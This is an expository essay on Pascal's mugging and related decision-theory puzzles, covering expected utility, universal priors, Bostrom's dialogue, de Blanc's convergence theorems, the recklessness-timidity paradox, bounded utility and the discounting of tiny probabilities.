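# Pascal's mugging and hostile modellers: whether remote threats and rewards should move a decision, and whether they cancel out

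## What Pascal's mugging is and why it seems to oblige a careful reasoner to pay

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a few dollars and promises an enormous reward for paying, or threatens an enormous harm for refusing. Nobody can check the claim, and hardly anyone would believe it. But the standard way of weighing options multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and the stranger can name an outcome so large that it outweighs the few dollars even after being multiplied by a tiny probability. The rule then seems to oblige the listener to pay. Most people who hear the case are sure that paying would be a mistake, but they disagree about which step of the argument is wrong.

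Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to bet on God. A related worry concerns powerful beings that never make an offer. They predict or simulate an agent, and what happens to the agent depends on what they find.

### Expected utility and priors

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value (its utility) times its probability:

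$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means being dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it. The rule therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on which is better, and a single outcome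 can decide the choice if its utility is extreme enough.

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence at hand into account. If a hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million, raising it to roughly even odds takes evidence about a million times more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that such evidence is easier to get than it sounds. When someone tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the results, that exact sequence had a prior of 1 in 1,048,576, yet one look at the paper is enough to make anyone believe it occurred.

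The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is a general method for setting priors. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and it halves the hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program. A ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program 1/1,048,576. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The mugging depends on the weight reflecting only the program's length, and not how long the program runs, how much memory it uses or how many people live in the world it describes.

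### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, set out the original case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. "Outside the Matrix" means that the visible world is a computer simulation and the stranger has help from whoever runs it.

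The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. Each added arrow stands for repeating the operation that one arrow fewer stands for.

- One arrow is ordinary exponentiation: 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- Two arrows repeat the exponentiation: 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- Three arrows repeat that: 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, 7,625,597,484,987 levels tall. The observable universe, with its 10^80 or so atoms, does not hold enough material to write it out in digits.
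- Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, and nothing in ordinary experience helps to picture the result.

The expression "3↑↑↑↑3" is six characters long, and a short program can specify the number. Adding a fifth arrow would make the number of lives incomparably larger, but it would add only a few bits to the hypothesis and so reduce its weight under the universal prior only modestly. Suppose the story about outside powers takes $K$ bits to specify and the number $N$ takes another $c$ bits. The prior is then roughly $2^{-(K+c)}$, and the expected stake is $N \times 2^{-(K+c)}$. The mugger can increase $N$ enormously while barely increasing $c$.

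*Pascal's Muggle* shows that the usual sceptical reply fails once the mugger's offer is large enough. If he offers to save a googol lives (10^100), a listener can reply that the full story (the laws of the higher universe, the mugger's state of mind, the reason for the offer) surely takes more than 332 bits to specify. Its probability is then below $2^{-332}$, or about $10^{-100}$, so the offer is worth next to nothing. But if he offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol, which is still tiny beside 3↑↑↑3), the same reply requires a story about a googol bits long. That is far more bits than the universe has atoms, and no story the mugger could tell is that complicated.

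Yudkowsky conceded in 2007 that magic powers are a more complicated hypothesis than the English words suggest, and that their probability is therefore minute. This does not remove the problem, because the probability is not small enough to offset the stakes. Even if it were written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

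The decision strictly depends on how much likelier the killings are if the listener refuses than if the listener pays. The mugger might kill everyone anyway, or kill them because he was paid. Yudkowsky answered that unless these possibilities balance exactly, whatever tiny difference remains is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and outweighs everything else in the calculation.

He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but it bothered him that he could not state his criterion for refusing. A person dismisses the mugger by reflex, but an artificial intelligence built to approximate Solomonoff's method would act on the result of its calculation. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but called this a hack. Such a penalty would give us reason to suspect that the galaxies are points of light on a painted backdrop, because a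 backdrop takes less computation than galaxies do.

### Bostrom's dialogue

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the case as a short comic dialogue without arrow notation. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, realises he has forgotten his gun, and proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring twice its contents to his house tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger replies that 2,000 times the contents should then be a bargain. Pascal has a good answer, which is that the wallet holds 10 livres, and while there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres tomorrow, the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower because the mugger probably does not have that much money.

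So the mugger changes his story and says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance of such powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15), and the chance that the man has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days in return for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

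Pascal loses the argument before the mugger names the size of the magical reward. When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered the probability as the promised sum rose, so the mugger got nowhere. When the mugger offers rewards by magic instead, Pascal agrees to a single probability for any promise, "however extravagantly generous". If that probability is $p$ and paying costs him $c$, then any promise larger than $c/p$ makes paying the better choice, however small $p$ is, as long as it is above zero. Pascal also has to value happy days without limit, each as much as the last, and he says that he does. He adds that he rejects risk aversion and does not discount the future, which the mugger says makes things easier but is not strictly necessary.

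Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's number is far too small. A thousand quadrillion is only 10^18, and he was willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of being a lord of the Matrix. He is right that a reader can avoid paying in Bostrom's version by starting with a lower probability than Pascal does. But when the mugger uses up-arrow notation, this doesn't work for anyone who sets priors by length of description, because they are not free to lower the probability whenever the mugger names a bigger number.

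### Why it is not simply Pascal's wager

Pascal's own argument used an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, lay it out as a table with two options, wagering for God or not, and two states, God existing or not. Every entry is finite except the one for wagering for God when God exists, which is ∞. Multiplying ∞ by any positive probability that God exists gives ∞, so wagering has the higher expected value however small that probability is.

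The wager's reliance on infinite utility undermines it. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads has the same expected utility as someone who wagers outright, because half of ∞ is ∞. The same is true of someone who wagers only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Hájek concludes that the argument is invalid, because even if all of Pascal's premises are true, it does not follow that one must wager for God. Infinite utility also violates continuity, an axiom of classical expected utility theory. Continuity requires that, for any three prizes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the prizes are salvation, a dollar and nothing, no such gamble exists, because any chance of salvation is better than the dollar.

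None of these objections applies to the mugger's offer, because its stakes are finite. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay halves the expected return, and continuity holds. When Bostrom's Pascal tries to back out by confessing to doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". The many-gods objection, on which rival gods with rewards of their own offset Pascal's, also becomes harder to make, because finite quantities cancel only if they match exactly. Hájek and Jackson note that a large finite reward would have served Pascal's purpose as well. His potential audience is finite, so one of the positive probabilities its members assign to God must be the lowest, and a reward big enough for that reader is big enough for the rest.

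### The same arithmetic with no stranger

According to *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on when to accept a probable loss, Pascal's mugging differs from a plain long-shot gamble in having an adversarial dynamic and a tiny probability that someone has more or less made up. Both affect how people feel about the case, but neither seems to cause the problem.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, one commenter asks whether a few easily made statements from him could really change anyone's estimate of the chance that he will torture an astronomical number of people. If a listener is vulnerable to that kind of reasoning, he says, "you can mug yourself just fine without my help". The mugger's words shift a probability only minutely, so they decide the matter only if everything else was already balanced to within that amount. Otherwise some other remote hypothesis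 had already settled the choice. Another participant gives the example that the existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for a god who torments people for ever if they steal from the cookie jar. A machine that maximises expected utility probably shouldn't destroy all cookie jars in response, since there is no reason to think that this hypothesis would outweigh the rest, but some hypothesis would.

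Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he had meant this general problem all along. Remote scenarios in which even the slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people would dominate every decision, and still more remote ones involving 3↑↑5 people would dominate those. When a reasoner is only predicting, the sum over all hypotheses converges because no hypothesis can contribute a probability above 1. The sum may not converge when the reasoner is weighing utilities, because they have no such limit.

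Peter de Blanc proved a precise version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considers an agent that sends numbers to an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen, and those probabilities never drop below some computable positive bound. Its utility is unbounded and grows, in absolute size, at least as fast as some unbounded computable function. De Blanc lists all programs and defines $B(x)$ as the largest output that any of the first $x$ programs gives for an input the agent has not yet tried. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often, while one divided by a hypothesis's probability stays under a computable limit. So infinitely many hypotheses have utilities larger, in absolute size, than one divided by their probability. Each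 adds a term of size 1 or more to the expected-utility sum, so the sum cannot converge.

The expected utility of trying the input is therefore undefined rather than too large. An agent in this position has no more reason to pay the mugger than to refuse him or do anything else.

The term has spread to other fields. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) applies it to the many hypotheses with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes that a risk assessor might face. The paper argues that before expected losses influence a decision, the assessor needs bounds on the hypothesis's probability and impact, and a survey of other hypotheses for which the product of the two is as large or larger. Yudkowsky complained that people also use "Pascal's mugging" loosely for any charitable appeal with high stakes, even when the probability is not small, and said this made him regret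 inventing the term.

### Predictors, copies and rewards for confusion

In a third form of the problem, the stakes depend on how the agent thinks. A modeller is a being that predicts or simulates an agent and decides what happens to the agent based on the result. The best-known modeller is the predictor in Newcomb's problem. She offers a closed box and an open one containing $1,000, and the agent may take the closed box alone or both. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted both. If she is right nine times in ten, whichever choice people make, those who take only the closed box average $900,000 and those who take both average $101,000. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. Decision theorists have argued over the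 right choice for decades.

A hostile modeller predicts an agent's choices, or runs simulated copies of the agent, to steer it against its own aims. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no such purpose. A hostile modeller may be as improbable as the mugger, with stakes as vast, and then the same calculations about remote hypotheses apply. But Newcomb's problem needs only a good predictor and a million dollars, so modellers can complicate a decision even without tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes.

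A modeller that rewards confusion gives an agent better outcomes for reasoning badly or for acting on a false belief. Suppose a predictor studies a class the night before an arithmetic test and pays a million dollars to each pupil it expects to sincerely work out 7 + 5 as 13. A pupil who writes 13 just to collect the money has made no mistake, so a predictor that pays for the written answer alone is offering a bribe rather than rewarding confusion.

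"Hostile modeller" is not a standard term. Writers speak of predictors who reward irrationality, gods who reward disbelief, or simulators who reward copies for doing what the simulators want. The closest established ideas are in the literature on Pascal's wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cites Martin's "perverse master" of 1983, a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. Yudkowsky's 2007 post mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and who would therefore reward only people who are wrong about whether he exists.

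### Where the replies part company

One response is that the utilities are wrong. Perhaps value has an upper limit and no outcome is 3↑↑↑↑3 times as important as a life, in which case adding arrows eventually stops mattering. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest way to make expected utility converge again. His other options are an uncomputable utility function, a utility function that depends on more than the agent's perceptions, and a smaller set of hypotheses.

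The problem may instead lie with the probabilities. Perhaps a claim to control the fate of $N$ people should become less credible as $N$ grows, at least in proportion, so that the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Or perhaps a reasoner should leave sufficiently small probabilities out of the expected-value calculation.

Someone who accepts both the utilities and the probabilities can still ask whether the mugger has compared the options fairly. He describes one remote consequence of paying but doesn't mention the remote consequences of refusing, or of giving the five dollars to someone else. Do those consequences match his offer closely enough to cancel it out?

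The last disagreement is over whether the agent should evaluate a single payment or a policy for all encounters of this kind. The argument for paying is about a single payment, but a person who is known to pay will meet more muggers, so it may be better to judge the policy. However, a policy of refusing strangers gives no guidance when there is no stranger, and a modeller can attach its rewards to the policy itself.

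## Paying, capping utility, or ignoring tiny probabilities

Suppose the listener settles on some small probability that the mugger will keep his word, and sticks to it however large the promise becomes. He can pay, put a ceiling on utility, or leave very small probabilities out of the calculation. In all three cases his beliefs stay as they are, and only the rule for acting on them is in dispute. (A leverage penalty, which lowers the probability in proportion to the promised stakes, changes the beliefs instead.)

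### Fifty thousand small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why each of these positions is hard to accept. In their example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks well worth taking. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

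Write $(x, p)$ for getting a payoff $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Beckstead and Thomas show that every agent must have at least one of three traits:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure payoff $x$, and any probability $p$ above zero, there is some finite payoff $y$ such that the agent prefers $(y, p)$ to $(x, 1)$.
- **Timidity.** There are a payoff $x$ and two probabilities $p > q$, as close together as one likes, such that the agent does not prefer $(y, q)$ to $(x, p)$ for any finite $y$.
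- **Intransitivity.** The agent sometimes prefers A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting from any sure payoff. If the agent is not timid, someone can always offer her a slightly less likely payoff that she prefers, and a finite number of such offers brings the probability down to any positive level. If her preferences are also transitive, she prefers the last offer to the sure payoff, which makes her reckless.

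The definition of timidity prevents the steps from getting so short that the probability sinks towards, say, one half and never passes it. The drop in probability that a non-timid agent tolerates may shrink as the probability falls, and a finite number of steps will still be enough. But it may not shrink as the payoff grows. Someone who would accept a 0.1 per cent drop to turn ten years into a hundred, but only a billionth of that once the payoff is 10^100 years, counts as timid. A person with bounded utility behaves this way, so anyone who thinks such behaviour sensible should reject the premise against timidity.

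The mugger's offer is like the devil's last ticket without the trades that led up to it. A reckless listener whose credence stays fixed will pay if the offer is large enough, and ordinary caution does not protect him. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Lara Buchak developed to allow for risk aversion, applies a function $r$ to probabilities before using them to weight utilities. A very cautious agent might use $r(p) = p^2$, which turns one chance in 10^16 into a weight of 10^-32. That weight is still above zero, so the mugger can outweigh it by adding another arrow to the number he promises. Beckstead and Thomas show that such an agent escapes recklessness only if her utilities have an upper bound, as in the standard theory.

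They mostly leave intransitivity aside and are not drawn to it, though they say their arguments could reasonably lead someone to take it more seriously. An agent with intransitive preferences can agree that each ticket is better than the one before and deny that the last is better than the first, but she still needs a way to choose if the devil offers all the tickets at once. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to the paradox, takes a more relaxed view. It argues that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people may then do without it, as they have for most of history, without being irrational. That entitles the listener to refuse the mugger but does not supply the criterion for refusing that Yudkowsky said he lacked.

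### Accepting the arithmetic

The best-known defence of recklessness is Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020); "fanaticism" is the more common name for nearly the same trait. A forum post on the paper, *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, describes a choice between two donations. One is certain to save a life. The other funds research into computing with positronium, a short-lived pairing of an electron and its antiparticle, and has a tiny chance of making arbitrarily many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson grants that preferring the research seems fanatical, but argues that refusing to be fanatical is worse. His argument does not assume that people should maximise expected value.

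Wilkinson's opening argument is a chain of trades much like the devil's. A commenter in the discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* objected that its premise, "Minimal Tradeoffs", is not that minimal, because it requires the same rate of exchange to be acceptable at every point in the chain. The objection is fair, and the definition of timidity leaves room for the same response.

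Wilkinson's next argument concerns choices that differ only in scale. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of saving 100 people to saving ten for certain. Now suppose both numbers are multiplied by a trillion, then by a trillion again. If her utility has a ceiling, the utilities of both prizes eventually get so close to it that she switches to the safe option, even though the odds and the ratio between the prizes haven't changed. She can avoid switching if she instead ignores probabilities below a cut-off, but then she has to treat two almost equal probabilities on either side of the cut-off completely differently.

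He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let remote and unalterable facts affect her choices. If value has a ceiling, the distance to it depends on how much good the world already contains, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Someone deciding on a donation today might have to study Egyptology first. Beckstead and Thomas have a numerical version, in which the entries are numbers of good lives:

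| | probability $p$ | probability $q$ | otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| B | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |
| C | $n + N$ | 0 | 0 |

Let $N$ be a trillion times $n$, and let $q$ be less than a trillionth of $p$. Suppose the $n$ lives in the first column of every row are in a distant galaxy, and nothing anyone does here affects them. Row A is what happens if the agent does nothing. Choosing B creates $n$ lives with the tiny probability $q$, and choosing C creates a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability. For some numbers of this kind, a timid agent will not prefer C to B, even though C looks far better, because the only difference that matters to her is the slight drop, from $p + q$ to $p$, in the probability that there are any lives at all.

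A related argument is that someone whose utility is capped may know that she would prefer the long shot whatever she learned about the remote past, yet still prefer the safe option until she learns it. Both arguments rely on totalism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the value of the lives in it.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) gives a reason to think that caring about distant facts can be sensible. In his example, humanity has fifty years to build one spacecraft before a black hole wrecks the Earth. It can choose between two designs, each of which works only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. If the first design's theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the second's is true, humanity is probably alone. Tarsney thinks it reasonable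 to build the second design, even at some extra cost, because intelligent life is then very likely to continue somewhere whichever theory is true. If he is right, it can be reasonable to care how the whole world turns out as well as what one adds to it. But his example does not make the trillion-to-one verdict in the table any easier to accept, and Beckstead and Thomas themselves say that modest dependence on distant facts might be tolerable.

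There is also an argument that even people who reject recklessness should act recklessly. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is true, each candidate theory $i$ comes with its own utility function $u_i$, and she treats moral uncertainty as she would any other kind. Suppose too that she goes along with the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own utility function is a weighted sum:

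$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n, \qquad \alpha_i > 0$$

If any $u_i$ is unbounded, so is $u$, however little confidence she has in the theory it represents. Beckstead and Thomas offer this partly as a reason to doubt that moral uncertainty works like ordinary uncertainty. She could instead act on the theory she finds most probable, which would avoid the problem.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) shows what accepting the arithmetic might involve outside fiction. Its mugger has no magical powers. He confronts a descendant of Pascal who maximises expected utility, and argues from research on human extinction and on how much humanity might achieve if it survives. His argument needs only a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's survival, which ordinary acts have. Bostrom has estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage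 point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, lowering it by one part in 10^16 is worth at least one life, far more than the wallet the mugger wants. Tarsney gives an example without a mugger. At any moment, a given person might just possibly be carrying an undetected pathogen that could end humanity, so an expected value maximiser might have to give up restaurants and go to work in full protective equipment.

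Pascal's descendant can't dismiss this mugger as a liar, but he can dispute the numbers. If some risk of extinction remains in every later century, surviving this one may add only modestly to the expected length of the future. The usual reply is that even a small chance of a very long future keeps the expected value enormous. The arithmetic is correct, but it will persuade only someone who already gives small chances of enormous outcomes their full weight. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* separates this problem from the objection that a theory is too demanding, because a theory could require huge sacrifices without being fanatical if it required them only when the benefit was likely.

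Recklessness also creates logical problems. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the prize is $2^n$ units of utility if that happens on toss $n$. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected utility is infinite, so the game is better than any prize it can yield. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless agent faces gambles of this sort, whether or not she uses expected utility. For any payoff $x_0$, her recklessness means there is an $x_1$ such that she prefers a half chance of $x_1$ to $x_0$ for sure, an $x_2$ such that she prefers a quarter chance of $x_2$ to $x_1$ for sure, and so on. She must then prefer a gamble with a $1/2^n$ chance of each $x_n$ to every one of its outcomes. She can avoid this only by giving up the principle that an option whose outcome is at least as good in every case is at least as good overall.

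Tarsney describes a choice between two such gambles. Both depend on the same toss of a blue coin, and one pays a better prize than the other however the coin falls. If the agent takes the better gamble, she can swap her prize, once she knows what it is, for a gamble on a green coin that is slightly worse than either blue one. She knows she would swap whatever she had won, because she prefers the green gamble to any single prize. So she takes the worse blue gamble to avoid the swap, and is certain to end up with less than if she had taken the better one and kept her prize.

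A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. These descendants can either build a utopia or look for a way round the limits. If they are reckless, they will probably put almost all their resources into the search and continue even as evidence mounts that it will fail.

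Even so, accepting recklessness may not commit anyone to paying a mugger. Another participant in the forum discussion thought that an expected value maximiser could probably avoid the mugging by using a decision rule with a more detailed treatment of strategic interactions, but called this speculation and had no concrete proposal. Such a rule would not help with positronium research, where nobody is trying to exploit the donor.

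### Putting a ceiling on utility

In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who maximises expected utility is timid if her utilities have an upper bound and reckless if they don't.

De Blanc's theorem gives a technical reason to bound utility. It shows that an agent with unbounded utility has no defined expected utility for an input it has not yet tried. De Blanc also notes that bounded utilities always have convergent expectations, so for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

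The proof shows why more evidence would not help. For any program that outputs $v$ for the untried input, de Blanc constructs another that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far and then, for the untried input, outputs a number whose utility has an absolute value of at least $v$. This second program fits the evidence perfectly, so the agent must give it some probability.

The probabilities cannot fall fast enough to compensate. For that, some computable function $F$ would have to stay above $B$, where $B(x)$ is the largest output of the first $x$ programs. No such function exists, because a programmer could write a program that finds its own position $p$ in the list and outputs $F(p)$, which would make $B(p)$ at least $F(p)$. In 2009 de Blanc extended the result from single inputs to whole policies, for agents whose utility depends only on what they perceive.

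This shows that an agent with unbounded utility and a very open mind needs a rule other than maximising expected utility, but not that value has a limit. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by Robert Aumann that appeals to people's actual preferences instead. If utilities were unbounded, then for any nonzero probability, however small, there would be some prize so valuable that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. Aumann considered this absurd.

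A ceiling stops the mugger from gaining anything by adding arrows, but it may not stop him from getting the money. Let $c$ be the cost of paying, $M$ the ceiling, and $p$ the probability that paying secures an outcome close to the ceiling. Paying is then better whenever

$$pM > c.$$

If a cap on utility limits the mugger's offer to a million times the cost of paying, and the listener thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that the mugger will deliver, the expected gain is ten times the cost and the listener should pay. He should refuse only if he thinks the chance is below one in a million.

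A lower ceiling on utility begins to distort ordinary judgements. Suppose one life is worth a million times the five dollars, and 8 billion deaths should count as 8 billion times as bad as one. The ceiling must then be at least 8 × 10^15 times the cost of paying. Even at that minimum, any credence above about 1.25 in 10^16 favours paying. Bostrom's Pascal, whose credence is one in 10^16, would only just refuse.

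The original mugging was a threat, so the listener's utility function needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. Beckstead and Thomas find the lower bound harder to accept, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A defender of the bound can agree with them about this, because expected utility theory allows utility to be bounded even if value is not. The bounds then reflect risk aversion when outcomes are very good and risk seeking when they are very bad.

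But the attitude has to be extreme. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life bring a person extremely close to the upper limit on utility, and she can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Avoiding the extra second of misery can count for more than multiplying her happy years by 10^70, in which case she takes the first gamble. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so she can't defend her choice as caution about remote possibilities.

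She might reply that a small drop in probability is serious when the payoff is already enormous. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle. A golden ticket has a 0.1 chance of being drawn, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An improved version saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred the mechanism fails and it saves only 999. A further version saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. Each step multiplies the number usually saved by ten and reduces the number saved after a failure by one. After 1,000 steps, the ticket saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099 and nobody if the mechanism fails. Someone with transitive preferences who accepts each step must prefer the final version to the original. A timid agent will refuse some trade of this kind, even though the payoff she is protecting is modest and unlikely to begin with.

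A ceiling on utility can also lead people to bet on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good records of an equally good past but cannot quite rule out that earlier generations forged them. Helping everyone alive adds almost nothing if the records are accurate, because the world is already near the ceiling, but there is plenty of room for improvement if they are forged. An agent with bounded utility may therefore choose a policy that would help only a few people, and only if the records were forged. Tarsney finds the same pattern in choices about extinction. Someone who thinks a wonderful future is likely may prefer a minute reduction in the risk of losing it to saving a life for certain, because the life would most probably add little to a world already close to the ceiling.

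Tarsney nevertheless counts bounded utility among the attitudes that rationality permits. An agent with bounded utility can keep her preferences transitive, never prefer an option that is worse however things turn out, and avoid the trap with the two coins. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* also argues for a moderate theory, on which people should not give up guaranteed goods for tiny chances of enormous value. But permitting a bound does not settle how high it should be. Tarsney allows an agent's utility to stay proportional to value until the number of lives at stake is too large to comprehend, and only then level off. Such an agent would pay nearly any mugger, even though her utility is bounded.

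### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714 that one should treat very improbable cases as if their probability were zero. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) revived the idea, which Monton named "Nicolausian discounting" after Bernoulli. If a listener ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, and thinks the mugger's story is less likely than that, he refuses without having to decide how much 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are worth or claim that some opposite possibility cancels out the offer.

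The main objection to ignoring tiny probabilities is that one can divide any likely event into unlikely ones. Suppose a raffle has a million tickets, and each wins a slightly different holiday. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 gives no weight to any of the prizes, so she would pay nothing for a ticket, although she is certain to win a holiday. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a one-half chance of ten years of happy life. That probability is well above the threshold, but ten happy years could go in countless ways, each with a probability below it. The offer's value would then depend on how finely someone describes the outcome.

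One repair defenders have tried is to ignore only outcomes that are many times less likely than the most likely one, so that something is always left to consider. However, the agent's choice would still depend on how she describes the outcomes, because she can split one likely outcome into many unlikely ones. Monton adds that if one option is at least as good as another in every case and better in some, the agent should choose it even when the threshold leaves the two tied. This prevents the simplest mistakes but does not help with options that are better in nearly every case and slightly worse in one.

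Beckstead and Thomas therefore construct a better version, tail discounting. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at each end, up to some small total probability. She compares options by the expected value of what remains and uses the extremes only to break ties. How finely she describes the outcomes no longer matters, because dividing a holiday into a million holidays leaves them all in the same part of the ranking. The mugger's reward is among the extremes at the top, so she ignores it.

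Someone who ignores tiny probabilities still needs a threshold, and the theory doesn't specify where it should be. If it is 0.00001, she refuses every offer with that probability or less. But at a probability of 0.000011, she would give up any sure thing for a large enough finite payoff, and it is hard to see why one of these bets is foolish and the other is not. Her preferences also become very strange near the threshold. She will not prefer creating 10^80 lives, with a probability one trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, to creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a per cent higher. Martin Peterson has suggested that the threshold might be vague, just as it is vague which long shots are objectionable. That removes the sharp line, but the location of the blurred region is still arbitrary.

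A mugger can also get around tail discounting by offering to slightly reduce a risk the listener already takes seriously. Suppose the listener thinks a vast catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and the mugger offers to reduce that chance by one part in 10^20. The catastrophe is much too likely for the listener to ignore, so he multiplies the reduction by the full size of the stakes and pays. Tarsney thinks real decisions are usually like this. People who vote or work to prevent a nuclear war change a middling probability very slightly, rather than making an impossible outcome barely possible.

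One could go further and ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities. Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences if every outcome could be at least a little better. For example, a wheel might have 1,000 equal sectors, each of which awards the person who spins it 1,000 years of life. In exchange for a sure extra year, she will always accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss, however large. Someone offers to add a year to every sector and take 1,000 years off sector one, and she agrees. He then makes the same offer for each of the other sectors in turn. After 1,000 trades, every sector has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so she has the wheel she started with, and if she paid a cent for each trade, she has lost ten dollars.

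Tail discounting does not produce circles of this kind, but Petra Kosonen showed in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that it is also open to exploitation, because it violates independence. This axiom says that if someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B. Suppose an agent's threshold is one in 1,000, and she has a one-in-100 chance of getting to choose between saving five people for certain and a one-in-20 chance of saving a million. If she gets the choice, she will try to save the million, because one in 20 is well above her threshold. Beforehand, though, her chance of saving the million is only one in 2,000, so she ignores it and will pay a small fee to commit herself to saving the five. She could have followed the same plan without paying, by choosing the five if she got the choice.

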